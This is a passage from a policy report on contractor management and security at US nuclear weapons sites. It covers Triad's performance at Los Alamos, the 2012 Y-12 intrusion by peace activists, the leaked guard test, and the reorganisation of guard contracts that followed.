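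These criticisms are serious, but other for-profit operators did well enough that it is hard to put all the blame on profit. Nearly the same partners ran Livermore under a nearly identical contract, and for fiscal 2014 they earned 87 percent of their performance fee and an extra year on the contract. The manufacturer Honeywell, which ran the Kansas City plant, earned 96 percent, according to ExchangeMonitor's *KC Plant Contractor Honeywell Tops NNSA FY14 Fee Earners* (2015). The anonymous official attributed Livermore's better record to a culture organised around projects. The consultant David Overskei blamed two problems that a nonprofit operator could also have had: a lack of senior managers with experience of precision manufacturing, and safety rules that NNSA's field offices interpreted inconsistently.

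The other reading is that LANS performed badly and the government penalised it under the contract. Jay Coghlan, Nuclear Watch's director, praised the fee cut as "an unmistakable message to contractors that they will be held accountable", although he also wanted the government to reconsider for-profit management. There is some evidence from Livermore that such penalties can change behaviour. Its operator failed to earn an extra year on its contract for fiscal 2013 after NNSA criticised its leadership. The operator then replaced the director and several managers, and NNSA praised the improvement a year later.

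James Conca, a nuclear waste specialist, thought the cut at Los Alamos was an overreaction to one person's "terrible mistake" and that taking the laboratory's profit "doesn't fix anything". The accident board's findings weaken his first point, since a sound review process should have caught one person's mistake. His second point is stronger, because LANS already had tens of millions of dollars at stake every year before the accident, and that did not prevent the accident or the plutonium pause. The penalties did lead to the removal of a poor operator, but only after NNSA had excused one failing score.

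The fee may also have made oversight worse. Przybylek thought NNSA began to micromanage the laboratory because it had to justify paying so much. At the waste repository, a safety-culture survey completed in January 2013 found that the department had used the operator's own incident reports against it when scoring bids and setting award fees, which encouraged the operator to report less. LANS had disclosed its waste-permit violations itself, and NNSA acknowledged this in the evaluation that gave LANS a zero for operations.

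## The Triad contract of 2018 and its record

NNSA asked for bids to replace LANS on 25 October 2017. On 8 June 2018 it chose Triad, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a nonprofit that already helped run five national laboratories. Triad took over on 1 November 2018. NNSA has rated Triad well above the level at which LANS lost the contract, but has also recorded repeated lapses in access control, computer security and incident reporting.

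### The second competition

NNSA had kept LANS on for an extra year while it finished choosing a new operator for Sandia. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) reported that Bechtel, the university's main partner in LANS, bid for the new contract with Purdue University. Two other teams apparently bid, one that included the University of Texas and one that included the engineering company Jacobs and BWX Technologies. If so, three of the four LANS partners tried to stay at Los Alamos, each with a different team.

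NNSA (2018) announced that Triad's bid offered the best value "when all factors were considered", but did not list the factors or explain how much security had counted. According to Leone, Triad argued during the competition that a nonprofit operator would help the companies involved see themselves as partners in a single national mission. Thomas Mason, Triad's choice for laboratory director, thought that under LANS they had seen themselves as managers of one isolated laboratory. The argument concerned cooperation between the weapons sites and had little to do with protecting secrets.

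The University of California has had a share in running Los Alamos since 1943, through every security failure there. Montgomery's *New Contract for Los Alamos National Lab* lists it among the partners in the outgoing company, so people are mistaken when they describe the 2018 award, as they sometimes do, as the university's return. The award changed the university's partners and made the operator a nonprofit again.

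Industry remained involved through Fluor and Huntington Ingalls, two large contractors that joined Triad's team as subcontractors. Under the contract, they share in Triad's fee and cannot charge a separate profit except on fixed-price work they win competitively.

### A smaller fee, with less of it at risk

NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017) gives the terms of the new contract and includes later amendments. The table compares the contract's terms with LANS's. Triad's first evaluation period, fiscal 2019, lasted only 11 months.

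| Term | LANS | Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About seven years, with up to 13 more for good performance | Five years, with five one-year options for NNSA to take up |
| Maximum fee | $73.3 million in fiscal 2007 | $43.5 million in fiscal 2019 |
| Maximum fee as a share of estimated cost | 4 percent | About 2 percent |
| Fixed fee | About $22 million | $20.6 million |
| Award fee | About $51 million | $22.9 million |

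NNSA more than halved the award fee, which depended on its ratings, and left the fixed fee nearly unchanged. This reversed its approach of 2005. Leone reported that the request for bids had capped the fee at $30 million a year, excluding work for other agencies, but the contract offered $40.8 million for NNSA's own work in the first year.

One clause addresses the complaint that LANS's managers did not stay long enough. If Triad removes a key manager within three years without NNSA's approval, it forfeits three years of that person's reimbursable salary and bonuses. The objection to one person being both laboratory director and company president still applies, because Mason held both posts.

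### The ratings

NNSA rates security under a goal that it calls "mission enablement", which also covers nuclear safety, environmental compliance, computer systems, finance, purchasing and legal work. The table gives Triad's results for six of its first seven years, all but fiscal 2023:

| Fiscal year | Overall rating | Award fee earned ($ million) | Mission enablement rating | Mission enablement fee earned ($ million) |
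|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Good, 66% | 15.2 of 22.9 | Satisfactory, 50% | 3.4 of 6.9 |
| 2020 | Very good, 88% | 22.4 of 25.5 | Very good, 80% | 6.1 of 7.7 |
| 2021 | Very good, 87% | 22.8 of 26.1 | Very good, 82% | 6.4 of 7.8 |
| 2022 | Very good, 87% | 23.2 of 26.7 | Very good, 80% | 6.4 of 8.0 |
| 2024 | Excellent, 91% | 25.4 of 27.8 | Very good, 83% | 5.8 of 7.0 |
| 2025 | Very good, 89% | 25.2 of 28.5 | Very good, 85% | 3.6 of 4.3 |

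The figures up to fiscal 2022 come from NNSA's *FY2019 Performance Evaluation Summary*, *FY 2020 Performance Evaluation Summary*, *FY2021 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2022) and *FY 2022 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2023). The fiscal 2024 figures come from Robbins's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (2024). The amounts earned for fiscal 2025 are calculated from the percentages in NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

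After a poor first year, Triad's overall rating rose sharply and then barely moved. Mission enablement was its weakest goal in fiscal 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. It was not the weakest in fiscal 2025 because NNSA had moved construction into a separate goal, on which Triad scored only 75 percent.

Triad's high rating was not unusual, since most of NNSA's operators did well in fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. These percentages also don't show how Triad performed on security, which was one of seven objectives under the mission enablement goal that year. The whole goal accounted for 15 percent of the award fee, down from 25 percent a year earlier. Triad would have lost about $4.3 million if NNSA had awarded it nothing for that goal, although the contract also lets NNSA deduct more for a serious failure.

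### Security lapses under Triad

NNSA has consistently praised the guards and the physical protection of nuclear material. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2019) called both programmes strong and noted a recent outside validation. In fiscal 2025, NNSA described the security programme as "robust and effective". NNSA was also mostly satisfied with physical security in LANS's last years, so the ratings since then show continuity more than improvement.

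The number of security incidents was a concern from the start. In fiscal 2019 the laboratory recorded its highest total in three years, counting both the department's Category A (more serious) and Category B (less serious) incidents. NNSA thought that many of them could have been worse. The increase over LANS's final years does not show that Triad was more careless, because the total also depends on how readily employees report mistakes. NNSA also found that the laboratory had no timely way to notify officials about missing or stolen government property, a weakness that auditors had criticised before the first competition.

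In fiscal 2020 Triad discovered improper access controls and inappropriate activities inside secure areas. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2020) described the past cases as isolated but mentioned new problems with access, including a near miss at one of the laboratory's technical areas. Managers immediately looked for the cause and took corrective action. NNSA was less happy with computer security and information technology, where it thought Triad had been reluctant to deal promptly with weaknesses that outsiders had found.

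The most troubling computer security case came in fiscal 2021. Triad had operated a website on Amazon's cloud service without federal approval and did not disclose a data breach there, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2021). It also hired a subcontractor that tested the laboratory's network by trying to break into it, again without federal approval. Employees inadvertently brought prohibited articles into restricted areas. NNSA nevertheless judged that Triad had exceeded expectations in protecting nuclear material and classified matter, and gave it 82 percent for mission enablement.

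NNSA's short summary for that year described all the computer failures as "several Cyber/IT challenges". Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022) complained that such summaries provided "scant information" and essentially whitewashed the operators' performance. NNSA has since released the full report, which largely supports the complaint about missing information. Even in the full reports, NNSA has blacked out parts of the security passages, so the public can often learn that something went wrong but not how much was at risk.

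In fiscal 2022 some security equipment was out of order, and Triad had not put compensatory measures (temporary substitutes) in place. NNSA did not disclose in its summary what the equipment was or how long the gap lasted. It wrote that multiple safety and security issues showed that improvements in the laboratory's culture "continued to lag expectations".

Computer security appears to have improved since then, though unevenly. Triad missed 13 of NNSA's 67 yearly requirements for computer security and information technology in fiscal 2020 and seven of 63 in fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Energy, Triad's delay in updating its processes led to a breach of employees' personal information. In fiscal 2025 it exceeded expectations in all four of NNSA's focus areas for computer security and passed an inspection of its readiness for computer attacks, whereas LANS had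 failed one in 2014. But Triad was still slow to authorise and reauthorise the security plans for its systems, which NNSA attributed to too many competing priorities.

Late reporting has proved harder to fix. In fiscal 2025 Triad was slow to tell NNSA's local overseers about drones flying into the laboratory's airspace and about an impaired security officer. NNSA gave no details of either case. It recorded the delays under the leadership goal, for which it rated Triad "excellent" at 93 percent. The incidents may have been minor, but federal overseers cannot judge that for themselves until they are told. NNSA also found that Triad's contractor assurance system still did not consistently give it reliable information.

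NNSA has praised some changes that make security cheaper. By fiscal 2025 Triad had identified 179 ways to make its security programme more efficient and had completed 34 of them. It had also cut enrolment in the Human Reliability Program, which monitors employees in the most sensitive jobs, by 20 percent, and planned to cut it by half. NNSA reasoned that this would concentrate resources on critical positions. That may be right, but the cut saves money whether or not the people removed needed monitoring, so it is better evidence of efficiency than of security.

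### Safety

Triad's worst accident happened in Seattle in May 2019, when a subcontractor broke the seal on a disused radioactive source it was collecting. This released caesium-137, which contaminated a University of Washington site. NNSA found that the subcontractor's workers had not understood the hazards. It blamed Triad for choosing and supervising the subcontractor badly and for being slow to take responsibility afterwards. The cleanup cost millions of dollars and delayed other work to secure radioactive sources against theft.

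NNSA gave Triad only 25 percent of the fee for its global security goal in fiscal 2019, mainly because of the accident. This cost Triad about $2.6 million. NNSA said it would consider a further deduction once investigators had reported. The fee later recorded in the contract for that year matched the amount based on the ratings, so NNSA apparently deducted nothing more. Triad finished most of the cleanup in fiscal 2021.

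Los Alamos also had repeated accidents, including injuries to workers lifting heavy equipment. NNSA concluded in 2019 that Triad had "not proven to be a learning organization". In 2021 it criticised Triad over the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Technical Report 46, which had raised concerns that led to the discovery of a possible gap in the laboratory's safety analysis. Triad had not found the gap itself. Also that year, water spilled from a ventilation system in the main plutonium building and disrupted work there for several months.

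Triad repaired one of the weaknesses that had damaged LANS. By fiscal 2024 NNSA considered the programme for preventing accidental chain reactions stable, mature and compliant, after years of rebuilding its staff. Triad then restored a process for recycling plutonium that the laboratory had lost in 2013, the year LANS stopped most plutonium work. Workers in the plutonium building still broke operating procedures often enough for NNSA to complain in fiscal 2025.

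### A larger and busier laboratory

The work at Los Alamos under Triad has differed from the work under LANS. NNSA wants the laboratory to be able to make 30 plutonium pits a year for new warheads. In fiscal 2025 Triad delivered the first pit that NNSA accepted for the stockpile, almost three months early. The plutonium building moved to round-the-clock work four days a week in late fiscal 2024 and began phasing in a seven-day schedule in April 2025. More people now handle plutonium, and for more hours, while construction crews install equipment around them.

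The workforce has also grown quickly. Triad hired 400 people for pit production in fiscal 2021, and the laboratory's hiring rate the following year was the highest in its history, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2022). Newcomers need clearances and training and may not know the local rules. The annual budget grew from roughly $2.5 billion when Triad arrived to $5.28 billion by fiscal 2025.

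These changes make it hard to compare Triad with LANS. A rise in incidents could come from worse management or from more people doing more sensitive work, and better protection could come from a larger budget. The pandemic also complicates comparisons for the early years. About 85 percent of employees worked from home for part of fiscal 2020, so fewer of them would have been near classified material during that time.

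Production can also compete directly with security, because staff have to stop work to count plutonium. In fiscal 2022, Triad staggered its inventories and used a one-time alternative method to free more working days for pits, which NNSA recorded as an accomplishment. Triad has since developed a system for monitoring plutonium during processing, and NNSA credits it with making production more efficient. Such a system could also detect a loss sooner than an occasional count would, but the extra production time alone gives Triad a strong reason to value it.

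The growth has also weakened the fee as an incentive. The contract set the fee for every year at the outset, and Triad is not entitled to more if the work changes. For fiscal 2025, Triad could earn $50.8 million for NNSA's work, about 1 percent of the laboratory's budget.

### The contract to 2028

In 2022 NNSA took up all five one-year options at once, according to Exchange Monitor. They run from 1 November 2023 to 30 October 2028, and GovCon Wire reported that NNSA had considered Triad's performance and price. The decision gave the laboratory stability during the expansion of pit production, but NNSA gave up the chance to decide each year whether Triad deserved another. At the time of the decision, at least ten months before the first option year began, Triad's record included one mediocre year and the undisclosed data breach. To put pressure on Triad, NNSA has since had to rely on the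 award fee, special deductions and the threat of termination.

A new competition would have to start fairly soon. NNSA issued its last request for bids about a year before Triad took over, and on the same timetable it would issue the next one in autumn 2027. NNSA has also been seeking an operator to take over the Savannah River Site in 2027, and staff shortages have delayed its competitions before.

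NNSA must tell Triad by 15 December 2026 how much it has earned for fiscal 2026, with $29.1 million of award fee available.

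## The 2012 break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through four fences at the Y-12 uranium plant and painted slogans on the building that stores the country's main supply of highly enriched uranium. Unlike most of the security failures at Los Alamos, this one was a physical intrusion. Sensors detected the intruders and a camera showed them on a screen, but the guards did not recognise what was happening.

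### The night of 28 July

Megan Rice was an 82-year-old nun, Greg Boertje-Obed a 57-year-old housepainter and Michael Walli a 63-year-old gardener. They had not expected to get far. Rice said they had assumed the first of the inner fences was electrified, according to *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists column by Peter Stockton and Lydia Dennett of the Project On Government Oversight.

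By 3 a.m. they had reached the plant's boundary, a six-foot chain-link fence with no-trespassing signs. *The Prophets of Oak Ridge* (Zak, 2013) reports that Boertje-Obed cut a flap in it with bolt cutters and no alarm sounded. They tied the flap shut with twine and climbed a steep ridge towards the plant. The boundary fence had no sensors. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told a House hearing that the alarms began at the three fences close to the building, because a sensor line along the ridge would have meant securing a much larger area (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

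They cut through the last of those three fences at 4:29 a.m., according to Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*, an extract from Zak's later book. Seventy-five feet of floodlit asphalt separated them from the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a new windowless building that cost half a billion dollars, according to The New York Times' *The Nun Who Broke Into the Nuclear Sanctum* (2012). Guards could use deadly force in this zone. The activists hung banners and crime-scene tape, sprayed slogans, splashed blood on the walls and struck a corner of the building with small hammers. When a guard arrived, they offered him bread and read him a message about disarmament, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015).

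The department has not published how long the guard took to arrive. Poneman testified that guards should have arrived within one or two minutes of the first alarm. The Independent's *Nun, 82, exposes the weakness at the heart of 'Atomic City'* put the delay at 20 minutes, and Gusterson (2015) wrote that the activists waited half an hour to be arrested. Stockton and Dennett say the guards responded at about 4:30, but that would have left the activists about a minute to decorate the building.

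The activists never got inside the building, and their hammers could not have broken through its wall. Poneman said many more layers of protection lay between the fences and the uranium. The break-in therefore showed that the perimeter had failed, but not that intruders could have stolen bomb material. However, a perimeter is supposed to give the guards time to respond, and attackers with explosives could have reached the same wall before the guards knew they were there.

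### What the guards missed

The three inner fences formed a system with sensors to alert the guards when something crossed and cameras to show them whether it was a person or an animal. The sensors worked, but the guards failed to check the alarms properly. NNSA later pointed out that an assessment in May 2012 had found the alarm system very likely to detect intruders, and the Inspector General did not disagree.

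A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). An officer posted inside the building, beside that spot, checked the alarm with a camera that could turn and zoom. NNSA allowed guards to assess alarms with such cameras only if they were locked in position, partly because an intruder might watch the camera turn and stay out of its view. Managers of the protective force thought this use of the camera was acceptable. The camera captured the activists breaking through, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the viewing glass.

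Another detection feature was broken. The Inspector General did not disclose what it was, but thought it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken. When they tested equipment, they checked only that a device was sending a feed, not that all its functions worked.

Officers inside the building then heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. They told investigators that workers often arrived outside after dark without warning. NNSA doubted this. The office that supervised the plant's shifts confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but said the approval process for such work included the guard company. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

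The first two officers to respond got their orders by cell phone, which the site's security plans generally prohibited. The plant's encrypted radio would have recorded the messages and let other guards hear them. Because the guards used phones, investigators had no complete record of what they told each other that night.

The first officer on the scene was Kirk Garland, who had 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites. He stayed in his vehicle for a short time, answering a call from a supervisor, and told investigators he noticed the activists only when they walked up and "surrendered". According to the Inspector General, he did not draw his weapon or keep it out of the activists' reach, did not secure the area, and let them wander and take things from their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover, he kept looking at other parts of the site. Garland later said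 he did not recall turning his back on the activists, and Rice said she never saw him take his eyes off them.

The supervisor took control, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area and sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles to look for other intruders. The slow response may have saved the activists' lives. Gregory Friedman, the Inspector General, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that marksmen on the force might have tried to shoot them if given a clear view.

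### Why the repairs waited

Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" rather than critical, which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, rated its cameras critical, and the department required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours. But a higher rating might not have helped much at Y-12, because NNSA's own policy set no repair deadline. A senior contractor official told investigators that Y-12 had to repair critical items within five to ten days, then conceded that this was a goal and not a requirement.

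Staff repaired the cameras within days of the break-in. Glenn Podonsky, who headed the department's independent inspectors, testified that one camera had needed 24 hours of work and another had only tripped a circuit breaker. Friedman suspected that a closer look would find more wrong than a tripped breaker. One repaired camera failed again within days, so not every fault was trivial, but that hardly justifies a six-month wait for repairs.

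In the meantime the plant relied on compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to check alarms where a camera was broken. Neile Miller, NNSA's deputy head, said in a written answer printed in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) that these temporary measures lasted because they often cost the contractor less than a repair. Pantex needed federal approval for such measures, but at Y-12 the contractor approved its own, and the federal officials on site believed they had no power to intervene.

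Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment. Nobody analysed whether several faults together left part of the plant exposed, because the plant's analysts chose a substitute for each fault separately. Guards often did not find out that a device was broken until they tried to use it in response to an alarm, so they could not compensate for the fault beforehand.

The sensors also gave hundreds of false alarms a day, according to Representative Loretta Sanchez, the senior Democrat on the armed services subcommittee. Animals caused many of them. Friedman thought the guards had become "numb" to the alarms, and a senior NNSA security official told his office that false alarms and overused compensatory measures together might have made the guards complacent. That is plausible, since guards had to check each false alarm in person in areas without a working camera. Poneman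 said after the break-in that the plant had greatly reduced the number of false alarms. If that took only weeks, the plant could probably have done it earlier.

Part of the repair backlog came from a project to improve security. Y-12 was installing new equipment under an $85 million programme and used its existing maintenance workers instead of hiring more, which left them less time to repair the old equipment. The department's own inspection that September found that NNSA headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians when Y-12 wanted more, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014). The inspectors also criticised fee incentives that rewarded finishing projects early and under budget.

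### The missing barrier and the cut patrols

Other parts of the plant had an extra barrier to slow intruders, but NNSA dropped plans for one at this building before it was finished in 2008. One official said the building was strong enough without it, while others told the Inspector General that the reason was money. The Inspector General's office thought such a barrier would have complicated or delayed the intrusion, and perhaps prevented it. The plant started adding fortifications around the building after the break-in.

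Fewer guards were also patrolling the site. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security funding. Headquarters officials attributed the reduction mainly to a smaller site and better technology. The guard company eliminated nightly interior patrols and reduced its roving patrols. It also announced plans to cut 70 jobs, but cancelled the cuts after the break-in. NNSA was therefore counting on technology to replace guards at a plant where guards were covering for broken equipment.

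Even so, Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012. Officials chose to put money and workers into new equipment while maintenance of the old equipment fell behind, and a larger budget might not have changed that choice.

### A top performer

Friedman, who had worked at the department for nearly 40 years, told Congress that Y-12 had been the department's "Fort Knox". B&W Y-12, a subsidiary of the LANS partner Babcock & Wilcox, operated the site. NNSA rated the company's security work "excellent" for fiscal 2011 and paid it a $51 million incentive fee for all its work, according to Sanchez. The security rating was based largely on the contractors' own assessments.

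Independent inspectors had been more critical. Podonsky testified that they had found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008, and that the plant corrected them in 2009 but conditions deteriorated in 2010 and 2011. The Washington Post reported that a classified 2010 inspection report had described broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. Mark Gaffigan of GAO told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the weapons sites generally had good standards and good plans to correct problems, but did not sustain the corrections. GAO had been concerned about the same pattern at Los Alamos.

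Stockton and Dennett added that nobody had run a full "force-on-force" exercise, a mock attack on the plant, since 2009. One might have exposed the broken equipment. But guards usually know that an exercise is coming, so it would have been a poor test of whether they still took alarms seriously at 4 a.m. on an ordinary Saturday.

### People, equipment or management

Some failures were clearly the fault of individual officers rather than of budget cuts or broken cameras. One officer had the activists on his screen and did not notice them, and another turned off an alarm without looking out of the window.

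But several people made similar mistakes that night, which suggests that their habits and training were at fault, not only inattention. Managers had let them get used to constant false alarms and unannounced night work, and had themselves misunderstood the rules about the moving camera.

Management deserves most of the blame. The broken camera and the failed detection feature were equipment faults, but all equipment eventually breaks, and the plant's managers decided how soon to fix it and whether to test it properly. Federal officials accepted the results. NNSA was directly responsible for leaving out the barrier and for telling the plant to plan for smaller budgets. Even working equipment might not have stopped the activists, since the guards ignored alarms that worked.

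### The leaked guard test

After the break-in, the department sent its independent inspectors to Y-12, and they planned to test the guards' knowledge on 30 August. At about 11 p.m. the night before, an inspector found a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the questions.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the copy got there:

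1. The inspectors e-mailed the test, with its answers, to "trusted agents" at B&W Y-12 and at NNSA's local office. They encrypted the message and asked the recipients to check the questions for accuracy.
2. B&W Y-12 forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. He sent it to two of his officers.
3. One of the officers sent back comments. He then told a daily meeting of supervisors about the "job knowledge questions" and e-mailed them to the shift captains so that they could prepare their guards.
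4. At least two captains passed the test down the ranks. One lieutenant printed copies for the guards.

Everyone at the guard company who gave evidence denied intending to cheat. The supervisors said they thought the document was a training aid and had not noticed that it was labeled a test in the heading. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but did not find their explanation credible.

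On 23 August the officer who sent the questions to the captains warned in an e-mail that it would be unwise to leave them lying around, or for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". When B&W Y-12 demanded an explanation, the guard company's reply included two copies of this e-mail, one of them without the words about an audit. The officer admitted deleting those words while considering whether to alter the record, but said he had decided against it and then printed the wrong version by accident. The company fired him because it thought he had not been fully truthful, but the Inspector General could not determine whether he had attempted a cover-up.

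Investigators could thus prove that the guards' supervisors had circulated the test, but not that they had meant to cheat. The inspectors' e-mail contained no instructions to keep the test secret, and the department's order on trusted agents did not mention written knowledge tests. But the officer's warning about an audit is hard to reconcile with the test being an innocent training aid. Earlier conduct at the plant also counts against the guards' account. In 2004 the Inspector General found that two members of the force had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance. The Inspector General also heard of similar improprieties at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

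The Inspector General also asked why the inspectors had sent a test to the people who were going to take it. NNSA's own security official at Y-12 had received a copy but did not think it was his role to comment. The inspectors said they asked contractors to check the questions because federal officials at the sites often knew too little about guard work to do it. NNSA rejected the Inspector General's criticism and blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted-agent arrangement. Both accounts can be true, but only the Inspector General's explains why the contractor official had the test.

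### Penalties for the contractors

The plant suspended nuclear operations for about two weeks while it retrained its staff. On 10 August NNSA gave B&W Y-12 thirty days to show why NNSA should not begin terminating its contract, according to Huotari (2012), in *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*. B&W Y-12's president and his deputy for operations retired at about the same time. The guard company replaced its general manager, according to Physics Today's *Security breach at US nuclear weapons plant prompts personnel changes* (2012).

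By mid-September six senior managers at the two companies had retired or lost their posts, and the guard company had fired, demoted or suspended five guards. The department reassigned NNSA's security chief and the most senior federal security official at the site until it finished its reviews. Representative Michael Turner, who chaired the armed services subcommittee, complained that as far as he could tell only Garland had been fired. By contrast, he said, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads after its nuclear mishaps.

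POGO's *Guard scapegoated in Y-12 security debacle* argued that Garland should be reinstated because the real problem was broken cameras and ignored alarms. If the Inspector General's account is right, Garland handled the arrest badly. But the perimeter had already failed by the time he arrived, and he had no part in maintenance decisions.

On 28 September B&W Y-12 announced that it would drop the guard company, which NNSA had by then made a subcontractor of B&W Y-12. NNSA gave B&W Y-12 another 30 days to defend its own contract and did not end the contract that year. But B&W Y-12 earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million for fiscal 2012, and the break-in accounted for $12.2 million of the shortfall, according to *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013).

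NNSA withheld all the fee tied to security and deducted another $10 million for overall management. The security fee must therefore have been about $2.2 million, less than 4 percent of the total fee. As with LANS after the 2006 removal of documents, most of the penalty came from the part of the fee that covered general management. The following year, B&W Y-12 earned 57 percent of its at-risk fee, the lowest score of any NNSA site, according to *NNSA Releases Detailed FY 2013 Fee Info for Weapons Complex Sites* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014).

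### The prosecution of the activists

At the September hearing, Representative Joe Barton asked Rice to stand up in the audience and thanked her for exposing the plant's weaknesses. Prosecutors first charged the three activists with trespassing, a misdemeanour, and damaging government property. When the activists refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carried up to 20 years in prison.

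A jury convicted them of sabotage and property damage in May 2013. In February 2014 the judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and the two men to 62 months each, and ordered the three to pay $52,953 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee (*Three Individuals Convicted Of Sabotage At The Y-12 National Security Complex Sentenced*, 2014).

The central issue in the appeal was whether the activists had intended to interfere with the national defence. In May 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one that they had not. The majority understood national defence to mean the country's capacity to wage war or resist attack. The activists had done about $8,000 of damage and delayed a shipment, but prosecutors had not shown that even the plant's 15-day shutdown affected that capacity. The majority also rejected the argument that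 the activists had diverted the guards from their duties, since "responding to intrusions is what guards do".

Judge Danny Boggs dissented because he thought a jury could reasonably conclude from the activists' own statements that they wanted to obstruct the production of nuclear weapons, however unlikely they were to succeed. The court upheld the convictions for property damage but threw out the sentences. It noted that the recommended prison terms for that offence alone would probably be much shorter than the time the three had already served.

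## Who employs the guards: contracts at Y-12 and Pantex after the break-in

On the night of the break-in, one company was responsible for the cameras and alarms at Y-12 and another employed the guards who relied on them. NNSA ended this arrangement within about a month by putting the guards under the plant's operator. It was also pursuing a much larger change, a single contract for Y-12 and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. That plan predated the break-in by more than two years and was meant mainly to save money. NNSA abandoned it in 2022.

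### The separate guard contract

NNSA's contract with the operator, B&W Y-12, covered the overall management of security, including maintaining the equipment and testing it, but excluded the guards. NNSA hired WSI-Oak Ridge under a separate contract to supply and train them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that this split responsibility for security and appeared to have led to conflicting priorities.

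Its best evidence came from the programme to install new security equipment. WSI told investigators that it had raised many concerns about the new features and recommended delaying some of the features. The two companies set up a working group, which identified several problems that it thought were significant for security and needed solving. The operator's project manager decided that many of these did not affect the protection of the plant's materials, and classed them as "enhancements" for another of the operator's departments to handle later. The manager could not tell investigators exactly how many had been dealt with by the time of the break-in.

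The guard company could thus object to equipment its officers would have to use, but the operator made the decision. Only NNSA had authority over both companies. The guards' complaints that nobody warned them about broken devices or night-time maintenance also fit this explanation, since one company had information the other needed.

The split does not fully explain the break-in. The Inspector General did not show that any of the postponed problems had let the activists through, and the officer who silenced an alarm without looking outside should have known better regardless of employer.

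By the end of August 2012, NNSA had moved the guard contract under B&W Y-12, making one company responsible for both the equipment and the guards.

### An upgrade that produced more false alarms

In January 2013, the DOE Office of Inspector General began an audit that looked again at the new equipment. Its report, *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), traced the project to 2004, when Y-12 decided to replace its old alarm system with Argus, a system developed at Livermore that NNSA had made its standard. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* is therefore wrong to describe the overhaul as a result of the break-in. Y-12 began switching to Argus around the end of 2011 and completed the project in 2013, on schedule and within budget, for more than $50 million.

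The project met all its formal requirements, partly because NNSA had reduced them. NNSA left out new wiring cabinets and sensors to stay within the $80 million it had made available. Argus was more sensitive than the old system, so when Y-12 connected it to the old sensors, false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent. The switch had begun months before the break-in, so the guards were probably already dealing with the extra alarms that night. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms still made up more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled in an average month.

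The site maps on the operators' screens also showed parking lots and other unnecessary details, and their labels for locations differed from those the operators knew. Managers told the auditors that nobody had raised these issues before the system went live, but the auditors found evidence of complaints from June 2011. That September the system's owner received a list of almost 150 discrepancies, which grew by October to almost 200, including 36 critical to the system's functioning. The project manager postponed dealing with them until after the switch, and security officials were asked not to raise them at daily project meetings.

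These complaints date from when two companies shared the work, but putting the guards under the operator did not resolve them quickly. Work on some of the problems began only after the auditors had started testing, and nearly half of the significant ones were still unresolved at the time of the review. Project managers with deadlines and the guards who have to use the result can disagree just as easily when they work for the same company.

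In late 2012, Y-12 paid consultants nearly $1.3 million, and they recommended reworking the system. This led to an estimate of about $300 million to meet all the plant's security needs, though NNSA told the auditors that the cost of fully installing Argus was unknown. Until the work was done, Y-12 planned to make up for the defects with extra staff, at significant cost.

NNSA blamed limited funding for the gaps. POGO replied that the agency had spent less than 65 percent of the money it had set aside. The unspent money, at most $30 million, would have covered no more than a tenth of the $300 million job, but it might have paid to replace some of the worst sensors.

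Y-12 later cut its high-security area by about 70 acres, according to NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026). The plant also built a new entry facility, installed six new sections of its perimeter detection system and renewed three old ones. NNSA expects to save $300 million to $500 million because workers cleaning up old buildings outside the new boundary will not need special clearances. The smaller area should also be easier to guard, although the announcement gave no figures for false alarms.

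### One contract for two plants

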